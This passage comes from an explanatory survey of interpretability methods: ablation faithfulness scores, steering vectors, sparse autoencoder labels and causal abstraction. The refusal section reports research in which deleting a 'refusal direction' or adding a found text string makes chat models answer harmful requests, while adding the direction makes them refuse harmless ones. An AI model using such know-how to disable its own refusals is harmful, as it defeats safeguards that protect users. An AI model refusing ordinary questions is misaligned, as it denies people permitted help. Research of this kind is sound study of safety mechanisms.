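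Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for a typical example. The phrase "the addition circuit" is therefore misleading for heads and MLP blocks, because other tasks also depend on them, and for neurons, because they vary from one sum to the next. A component that fails the specificity test may still have a definite function that many tasks use, such as retrieving an earlier word, so the failure is evidence only against the label "addition".

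Ablation evidence is clearest when the model switches from one competent behaviour to another. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples add 1 to every sum, so that 1 + 1 = 3. Ablating a set of heads lowered the model's accuracy on this task to 0, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100 per cent of the time. General damage would be unlikely to leave ordinary addition intact, so the result is good evidence that the heads contribute the extra 1.

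### How the method changes a circuit's score

The choice of ablation has its largest effect when researchers test a whole circuit, because they then replace everything outside it. The usual faithfulness score for the Mary and John task is

faithfulness = circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference × 100

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87 per cent, making small changes to the method. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. Scores rose when they computed the averages from more sentences, and when they ablated individual connections instead of the whole outputs of heads. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed ablates connections at the word positions that the circuit specifies. Its median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full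 model did.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives much higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the first method gives 100 per cent, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. The second method averages 75 and 200 per cent and gives 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that scores differed greatly between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

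Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method gives the true score, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come directly from a known program, so how it works is already known. It reports what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information and zero ablation destroys it, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but only because they used resampling while the answer key assumed zero ablation. All three were perfect when scored against a key that assumed resampling.

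To explain why GPT-2 small produces a name at all in the Mary and John task, a researcher should use zero ablation, because averaging activations over sentences with other names preserves the information that a name comes next.

Later papers differ on whether the choice of ablation method changes the result. *Circuit Condensation* found its circuits by resampling and then retested some with mean ablation, on a task about completing code documentation. Under mean ablation, circuits from Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one from Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method gave identical results, and Li and Subramani's conclusions about specificity also held under mean ablation. A result may therefore depend on the method, which researchers can check by trying more than one, and a paper that reports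 only "87 per cent faithful" without naming the method is leaving out part of the result.

### What "necessary" means

Calling a circuit necessary requires at least an experiment that removes it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) aims to test whether a circuit is "both necessary and sufficient", but its faithfulness test replaces only neurons outside the circuit, which tests sufficiency. In the max example, a circuit of *a* alone would pass this test, because *y* is still 1 without *b*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a test called completeness, in which removing the circuit should do about as much damage as ablating the whole model. The circuit of *a* alone fails that test, while the circuit of *a* and *b* passes.

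Researchers disagree about what a successful ablation shows. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, on the third level of the causal ladder, and count "necessary" as one level too strong for an ablation. One reason is that a claim of necessity is about what would have happened on a particular input, which requires a model of what stays fixed. The other is that, under their scoring guide, a test of necessity should also show that no alternative achieves the same behaviour.

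The first requirement is easy to meet for one component and one sentence because, as Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the input and the intervention fully determine a network's output. But rerunning the sentence with the component set to zero can't settle whether zero is the right way to represent the component's absence. A head might look necessary under resampling, because wrong information leads the model to a wrong answer, and unnecessary under mean ablation, because another head then supplies the right one. The second requirement is much harder to meet because it involves ruling out every alternative.

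Other researchers use "necessary" relative to a particular experiment. *Verdicts*, a web page that proposes standards for claims about mechanisms, allows the word if removing the components does more harm than removing a random set of the same size, and if the claim names the ablation method. Researchers can measure necessity in this sense, and others can check it. But the thresholds differ. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90 per cent, falling to 85 without random components and to 60 without the circuit. Li and Subramani's formula gives a necessity of (85 − 60)/90, or 0.28, which they would count as evidence that the circuit matters. By the standard in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing a necessary circuit should bring accuracy close to zero, so this circuit would not qualify.

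Under the strict usage, "necessary" keeps its ordinary meaning, that the model could not do the task otherwise, but hardly any ablation study could then use the word. The relative usage suits a methods section that defines it. In an abstract, readers are unlikely to infer the missing conditions, so it is safer to write "setting these heads' outputs to their averages lowered accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent on these prompts; doing the same to random heads lowered it to 85 per cent".

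## What does steering show, and when does a feature deserve its label?

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is usually a difference of means, the average activation on prompts with some property minus the average on prompts without it. With α = 1, the activation moves by the distance between the two averages. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share and keeps every average difference between them. Harmful and harmless requests differ in how much damage an answer could do, but also in topic, in tone, and in whether the model is about to refuse. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) adds that if there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same vector. In an invented two-dimensional example, harm is the direction (1, 0), rudeness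 is (0, 1) and threats are (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could then mean that one set contains more threats, or that it is both more harmful and ruder.

### Is refusal "mediated by a single direction"?

The best-known steering result concerns refusal, when a chatbot declines a user's request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at many points in the network, and kept the direction that worked best on a separate set of requests. Deleting this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked about the benefits of yoga, one model declined to answer, saying yoga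 "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on a test of general knowledge without the direction and 79.9 per cent with it, and most other models' scores also hardly changed. Accuracy fell consistently only on a test about common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues also observed the direction without editing any activations. In one small model, they found a string of text that made the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The string also lowered activation along the direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. This is only one string in one model, but it connects the direction with refusal in unedited runs.

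"Mediated" fairly describes these results in the weak sense that some of the request's effect on refusal passes through the direction. In the strong sense, the effect would have to pass through the direction because the direction carries information about refusal. Arditi and colleagues don't claim this. They write that the meaning of the directions "remains unclear" and that the directions might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead. The answer about yoga fits that suggestion, since the model gave danger as its reason.

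Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested what else such a direction affects. They took prompts that Gemma-2-9B-IT already declined, such as requests to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and added a vector for the difference between harmful and neutral requests. The model still declined but began to talk about harm and illegality. Such words and phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same length gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The exact figures are rough, since the test used only ten prompts and a fixed word list, but the difference is large. The direction evidently affects the model's grounds for refusing as well as its decision to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the directions for harm and for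 refusal are almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.16). A vector built by comparing harmful with harmless requests can easily mix the two.

The word "single" has drawn more criticism than "mediated". Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal more likely. Deleting it had to make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones alone. In every model they tested, they found not just other directions but whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions. A cone consists of all the mixtures

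r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative

of n basic directions b at right angles to one another. Mixtures from inside the cone also affected refusal, although the weakest of them did less as the number of dimensions grew.

All these directions might belong to one mechanism. If two directions are at right angles, deleting one leaves the activation's position along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can connect them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one direction lowered the activations' alignment with the other in later layers. So they searched for directions that stayed unaffected by each other's deletion at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together prevented more refusals.

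Optimizing for effects on the output can find pathways the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed for patching. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern by finding real text that lowers activations along one of the independent directions, though they had to search for that text too. They also trained every direction on the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have prevented them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

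Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests with missing information, and requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them at full strength made three models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The refusals differed in style. One direction made the model point out that it isn't human, and another made it say briefly that it was confused.

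Deletion separated the categories more clearly. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, deleting any one category's direction reversed at most 14.1 per cent of refusals in a shared test set. Deleting the general safety direction, the closest to that of Arditi and colleagues, reversed only 1.8 per cent, while deleting a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 81.1 per cent. The 1.8 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that deleting the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, so these figures may be unreliable. If the 81.1 per cent figure is right, deleting one direction can still switch off most kinds of refusal, provided it is computed from a broad enough set of examples.

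Arditi and colleagues' title is therefore accurate as a claim that such a direction exists, and they describe the paper as "more of an existence proof". It is wrong if readers take "single" to mean that refusal depends on only one direction, or "refusal" to cover every kind. Later papers can easily adopt the broader reading. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) summarises the finding as "refusal mechanism is mediated by the single direction in LLMs". That wording changes "a" to "the", adds a mechanism, and extends the result from 13 chat models to language models in general. Joad and colleagues are more careful, and write that they do not use their interventions "to establish causal mediation".

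### When steering works only on average

Refusal is an unusually easy behaviour to steer. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy and willingness to be corrected. Each question had one option that expressed the trait and one that did not. They computed the steering vector as the average difference between the activations at the two options, applied it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the logit difference between the option with the trait and the other one.

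The question's steerability is the slope of this score against the strength. The slope is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it has the opposite effect.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the questions had negative slopes. An average can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and half a slope of −1, the average is 1, and a paper could truthfully report that steering increases the trait. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) also found that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded to steering at ordinary strengths. Much stronger steering almost always moved the logits, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

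Part of the variation was unrelated to the trait. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the option with the trait was A or B, so the vector could not simply represent a letter. Even so, steering worked better in some datasets when that option was A, and in others when it was B. They warn that a vector may not correspond to the intended concept at all. Calling such a vector "the sycophancy direction" would hide that its effect depends on the order of the answers.

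Researchers can partly predict which vectors will be unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 such datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the average difference. When the individual differences point in different directions, their average may not describe any of them well. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that, across 20 concepts and three models, the question put to the model accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in a concept's direction, so no single vector could suit every question.

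### From controlling a behaviour to representing a concept

"This vector controls formality" can mean only that adding the vector makes the text more or less formal, while "the model represents formality along this vector" is a claim about the model's unaltered activations. Either can be true without the other. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes cases where a concept is present in the activations but steering has no effect, because the direction isn't aligned with anything that changes the output.

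The reverse gap appears in the two-number example used for probes, in which the model scores "are" against "is" by computing 3a + 0b. Steering with (1, 0) raises the score by 3. Steering with (1, 5) also raises it by 3, although most of that vector points along a number that the model ignores. No measurement of the output can tell the two vectors apart. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the general case. If a matrix J gives the change in each logit for a small change in the activation, then

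J(v + v₀) = Jv whenever Jv₀ = 0

Whenever such a v₀ exists, infinitely many vectors have the same effect, at least for small pushes.

They also tested this on five traits, including formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait's score by only about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations on average. But their claim that such vectors produce "identical outputs" goes too far. In a further test, for formality in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an added vector as long as the steering vector moved the next-token logits by a distance of 40.9, compared with 43.7 for steering itself. The outputs clearly changed, even if a classifier scored them as equally formal. The experiments support the weaker claim that many different vectors can produce similar scores for one trait. Braun likewise found that vectors built from differently worded prompts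 pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

Three kinds of further evidence can connect control with representation: transfer, specificity and naturally occurring values.

A vector that stands for a concept should also work on prompts unlike those used to derive it. Tan and colleagues changed the system prompt or the user's message and found that steering often still worked, but usually less well. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9 per cent of harmful test requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with its default one.

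Steering should also be specific, changing the concept and little else. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that, in the largest of three models, vectors trained by one common method lowered accuracy on school arithmetic from 97.0 to 6.6 per cent, while asking for the same concepts in the prompt lowered it only to 93.4 per cent. Side effects can also involve other concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a "happiness" vector that made a model more willing to follow harmful requests.

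The simplest control for specificity is a random vector of the same length, because adding any large vector may change the output. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding a harm direction seemed to reverse 23 per cent of the judgements made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the researchers scaled the harm direction to the same length as a random control, it reversed none. They now base the causal claim on a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in which 33 per cent of replies flipped.

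Finally, the model's own activations should vary along the vector as the concept varies, and the push should stay within the range of that natural variation. In Khindkar and Povarova's experiment, a push equal to the natural distance between harmful and neutral requests raised the rate of harm-related words from 2.55 to 7.11, so the effect doesn't depend on an extreme push. Trained vectors can be much further from anything natural. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) examined the 10 per cent of dimensions in which a model's activations vary most. A random vector would have about 10 per cent of its squared length there, but the trained vectors had only 1 to 2 per cent, so they mostly push where ordinary activations hardly vary. The model might still use those dimensions, because small variations can have large effects, but successful steering can't establish that it does.

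By these tests, the refusal direction is better supported than most steering vectors. It has effects at natural strengths, and in one model it varied with refusal when nobody edited the activations. The evidence is weakest on what the direction represents. To tell whether it represents harm or refusal, researchers need cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it wrongly refuses.

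### How sparse autoencoder features get their labels

With a steering vector, the researcher starts from a concept and looks for a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order: training produces thousands of directions, and someone names them afterwards. The SAE turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as b + Dz. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average of

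‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ · Ω(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as more features activate or as they activate more strongly, and λ sets its weight. Neither term depends on whether a feature has a meaning people would recognise, or on whether the model uses it.

Good training scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. Researchers can check whether it has by using artificial data generated from known features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one such test with 128 true features. An SAE that kept the 20 strongest features for each input recovered 98.4 per cent of the true features, but when it kept 50, it recovered only 23.4 per cent. Nobody has a list of the true features for a real language model, so researchers can't run the same check there.

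A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. A good label should predict whether the feature is active on new passages. Joshi and colleagues place this evidence on the lowest level of the causal ladder. A successful prediction supports the claim "this feature is active on text about harassment", but not "the model uses this feature to recognise harassment".

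Even the narrower statement needs well-chosen tests. A feature that activates on all insults will pass as a "harassment" feature if the contrasting passages are recipes and weather reports. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend testing with near misses, which are passages that resemble examples of the label but don't fit it. They also distinguish what activates a feature from what the feature does to the output, since descriptions of the two can differ.

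A feature's label can depend on the examples used to choose it. Joad and colleagues used a language model to help name the features that were active during refusals. Some features received a label about harm when the examples came from one dataset and a label about the model's limited capabilities when the examples came from another. With only one dataset, they would have found only one of these labels, and it might still have scored well on held-out text from that dataset.

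### Random networks and larger dictionaries

If labels describe what a model has learned, features from a network that has learned nothing should be harder to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with randomized parameters. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs scored similarly on the accuracy of automatic labels and on reconstruction quality.

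The labels may still have been correct. A random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature in it may respond reliably to one word, and "active on the word 'river'" would be a correct label. But the label would describe the text, not anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't guarantee that the features matter to the model's computation. They recommend using random networks as a routine baseline and measuring how abstract features are. A feature that responds to legal threats in many wordings would be better evidence of learning than one that responds to the word "lawsuit".

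Labels can also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from the larger ones into the smaller. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports, in its summary of the results, that about a third of the larger dictionary's features were absent from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues also trained further SAEs on the features and found that those of a larger dictionary could be broken down into combinations of simpler ones.

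Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for plural nouns. A larger dictionary might replace it with separate features for plural people, plural animals and plural objects, which researchers call feature splitting. Or it might keep the general feature but add one for "children" that activates on that word instead of the general one. This is called absorption. A researcher who deleted the general feature and saw no change after "children" might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical number there.

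The missing features show that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, and splitting shows that the units depend on the dictionary's size. These results don't fully support Lin and Liu's inference that, without a uniquely correct set of features, the dictionary is arbitrary and researchers have no justification for attributing a behaviour to one feature. The requirement that few features be active at once still rules out most alternative dictionaries, and a feature can affect the output even if another dictionary would divide it. "A feature for plural nouns in this dictionary" is therefore accurate, but the results undermine the phrase "the model's plural feature", which assumes that other dictionaries would contain it too.

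### Editing a feature without discarding the rest

To find out what a feature does, researchers change its strength and run the rest of the model. The simplest method is to encode the activation, change z to z′, and put b + Dz′ in place of h. But the reconstruction is never perfect. The original activation is h = b + Dz + e, where e is whatever the SAE failed to capture, and this method discards e along with the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping it:

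new activation = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose the model's preference for "are" is the sum of the two numbers in the activation h = (3, 1). The SAE has a "plural" feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and b is zero. The reconstruction is then (2, 0), and the error e is (1, 1).

| Edit | Activation | Preference for "are" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Replace h with the reconstruction, feature unchanged | (2, 0) | 2 |
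| Replace h with the reconstruction, feature set to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Set the feature to 0 and keep the error | (1, 1) | 2 |

The simple method makes the feature seem to account for the whole preference, because the score drops from 4 to 0. But half of that drop comes from the reconstruction, as the second row shows. Keeping the error gives the effect of the feature alone, a drop of 2.

The remaining preference of 2 comes from the error, which in this example also favours "are". Setting the "plural" feature to zero therefore doesn't remove all the information about grammatical number from the activation, and a small effect doesn't show that number is unimportant. The edited activation may also be one the model would never produce on its own, so the edit needs the same controls as a steering vector.

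A comparison with random features can partly make up for the simpler method. Khindkar and Povarova encoded and decoded activations this way and set 250 features associated with harmful requests to zero. Gemma-2-9B-IT then refused 55 per cent of harmful requests instead of all of them. When they set random features to zero, refusals stayed at their usual level, even though those activations had also gone through the imperfect reconstruction. Poor reconstruction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

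### Useful features with doubtful labels

Many SAE researchers want to control a model or find something interesting in it, and a feature can serve either purpose even if its label is wrong about the mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues explicitly accept this. A paper with either aim has to show that the feature does the job better than the alternatives, and simple alternatives are often strong. One benchmark tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A difference of means computed on ordinary activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for one computed on SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap, but it gave no advantage here.

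The choice of baseline also matters in classification. Some studies found that classifiers built on SAE features did better than classifiers built on the model's activations at the last token. This apparent advantage shrank when other researchers let the baseline classifiers combine activations from several tokens.

The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for, because a difference of means requires a concept to start from. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a small SAE on the differences between activations for unsafe and safe answers. It split their "unsafe" steering vector into several parts, some of them related to rejecting requests. Removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Joad and colleagues used SAE features to explain why quite different refusal directions had similar effects, and found a small core of features that many kinds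 of refusal share. Both findings depend more on the results of editing or comparing the features than on whether each label was exactly right.

Joshi and colleagues argue for stating causal claims precisely, but they acknowledge that interpretability methods can be useful without proof that they have found the right concepts. They mention research in which concepts taken from a chess program helped grandmasters improve. Their reservation is about new situations. If a feature labelled "harmful request" has worked well as a control on 200 prompts, that supports using it on similar ones. But a developer who expects it to work on an unfamiliar kind of harmful request is relying on the label, so it matters whether the feature responds to harm or only to the wording of the test prompts.

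## What would justify saying that a model implements an algorithm?

Two people can add 1, 2 and 3 and both get 6, even if one adds 1 and 2 first and the other adds 2 and 3 first. They use the same information but follow different algorithms. Saying that a model "uses" something is a claim about one piece of information, while saying that it "implements" an algorithm is a claim about which quantities it computes between input and output, and how each depends on the ones before it.

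The most developed account of what the verb requires comes from causal abstraction, a theory about when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply it to networks and algorithms. A mapping τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second mapping ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

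τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

for every change i that the mapping covers. The requirement about changes is there for a reason. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out decades ago that if a mapping only has to match one sequence of states to another, almost any physical object can be said to run almost any program.

### Swapping a subtotal

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm has two steps:

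subtotal = x + y

output = subtotal + z

The hypothesis is that some location in the network plays the role of the subtotal. To test it, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the same swap replaces a subtotal of 3 with one of 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. This test is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a stricter standard of success, because the output must match the algorithm's prediction exactly rather than merely change.

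Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report

interchange accuracy = pairs where patched network and patched algorithm agree / all pairs tested

Suppose that x, y and z are independent digits from 0 to 9, all equally likely. The score then depends on what the location really holds:

| What the location holds | Output when (4, 5, 6) is swapped into (1, 2, 3) | Interchange accuracy over all pairs |
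|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 100% |
| Only x | 9 | 10% |
| The full total, x + y + z | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6.7% |

The low scores are above zero because the outputs sometimes agree by chance. For instance, a location that holds only x gives the predicted output whenever both inputs have the same y.

The test can't distinguish the hypothesis from one alternative, in which the location holds x and y separately, not yet added. In that case, the swap brings over both 4 and 5, and the output is again 12. To find out whether the addition has happened, a researcher has to try swapping x without y.

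In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested which quantities they could swap inside GPT-2 small, after training it to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, without errors. Up to layer 4 they could swap each number separately, so the model hadn't yet added anything. By layer 11 they could swap only the full total. In the layers between, the subtotal x + y fitted better than x + z or y + z, but was only partly accurate. They conclude that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The claim that GPT-2 small adds the first two numbers and then the third would therefore be too strong.

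An algorithm that adds all three numbers in a single step had perfect interchange accuracy at every layer, but only because it specifies so little internal structure. Pîslar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. An algorithm with more internal structure can be wrong in more ways, so an accuracy score means little without a description of the algorithm.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes every change that should make no difference according to the hypothesis, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. An interchange intervention, by contrast, makes a change that should alter the output in a particular way. For example, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 7) have the same subtotal, so exchanging their activations at the subtotal's location should leave the first answer at 6. If the location held only x, the answer would become 5.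 Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can be replaced with those from any input.

### Modular addition

The strongest case for "implements" comes from a much smaller network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after their sum is divided by 113. It was trained on 30 per cent of all possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but it learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

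In their account, the network places each number on a circle and adds angles, much as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, and three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network works in three steps:

1. It turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two inputs by the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
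3. It gives each possible answer c a logit built from cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, for example, the right answer gets a cosine of 1 and its neighbour gets 0.998. The network adds up the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each frequency gives high cosines to different wrong answers, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

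Much of the evidence comes from reading the weights, so it depends less on a search for a suitable mapping. The embedding matrix contains six frequencies of non-negligible magnitude, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights that turn MLP activations into logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted function of a + b explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along each direction. A formula made up of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this formula, the network's error on new pairs went down, so the part of the output that the formula doesn't explain seems to be mostly noise.

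Ablation supported the analysis of the weights. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent slightly improved it. The account also helped the researchers discover that the network had been building the mechanism before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. They measured the error with only the five frequencies present, and again with all five removed, and both measures changed smoothly well before the jump. The jump came when training removed what the network had memorised.

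Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, a web page that rates published claims about mechanisms, puts this result in its top category, "validated (within scope)". It rates the 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task two categories lower, as "causally suggestive", partly because that circuit's score depends on the ablation method.

### Clocks and pizzas

The phrase "within scope" matters because similar networks can perform the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer followed the clock algorithm. Another, whose attention weights were fixed so that it couldn't use them to multiply, also placed the numbers on circles but computed the sum differently.

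The network averaged the points for the two numbers it was adding. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and so do 11 and 2. The midpoints of these pairs, and of all other pairs with that sum, lie on the same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza". The method can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

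The two algorithms give these logits for each frequency:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock and pizza algorithms both normally give the right answer the largest logit, so the answers alone don't distinguish them. But the clock gives the right answer the same logit for every pair of inputs, while the pizza gives it a smaller logit as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. The network with fixed attention showed this dependence clearly, and the standard transformer did not. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits.

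The clock formula explained about 75 per cent in the same network. A researcher who had tested only the clock would have found circles in the weights and a fairly good fit, and might have reported that this network, too, implements the clock algorithm. Testing a prediction on which the two algorithms disagree exposed the mistake.

The result rules out calling the clock "the algorithm that transformers learn for modular addition", but it doesn't overturn the claim about Nanda and colleagues' network, since the standard transformer here also behaved like a clock. Networks switched between the clock and the pizza as Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, and some used neither. Many ran several imperfect copies of the pizza in parallel. The network with fixed attention was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because each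 circle made up for the others' weak spots.

Whether clock and pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings, because two algorithms can differ in detail and still be versions of the same abstract one. A paper that uses the phrase "the same algorithm" therefore needs to state how much detail it is ignoring.

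The choice of mathematical tool can matter as much as the level of detail. Earlier researchers who studied modular multiplication found every frequency present, with no simple pattern, which suggested a messier algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), that result came from analyzing the network's activations with a transform suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

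### When the mapping does the work

A better mapping can reveal an algorithm, but a flexible enough one might make a network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define "implements" relative to a class of permitted mappings. Their main example is a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. A square and a circle followed by a star and a heart should get "yes", because the objects differ within each pair. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons in the trained network until they allowed rotations of the activation space.

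Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
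- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network already performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if each input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complex mapping can identify the input from its activation, look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The network then passes the test regardless of how it computes its outputs.

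The experiments dropped the theorem's last condition. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on a version of the Mary and John task, using an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy, although they couldn't do the task at all.

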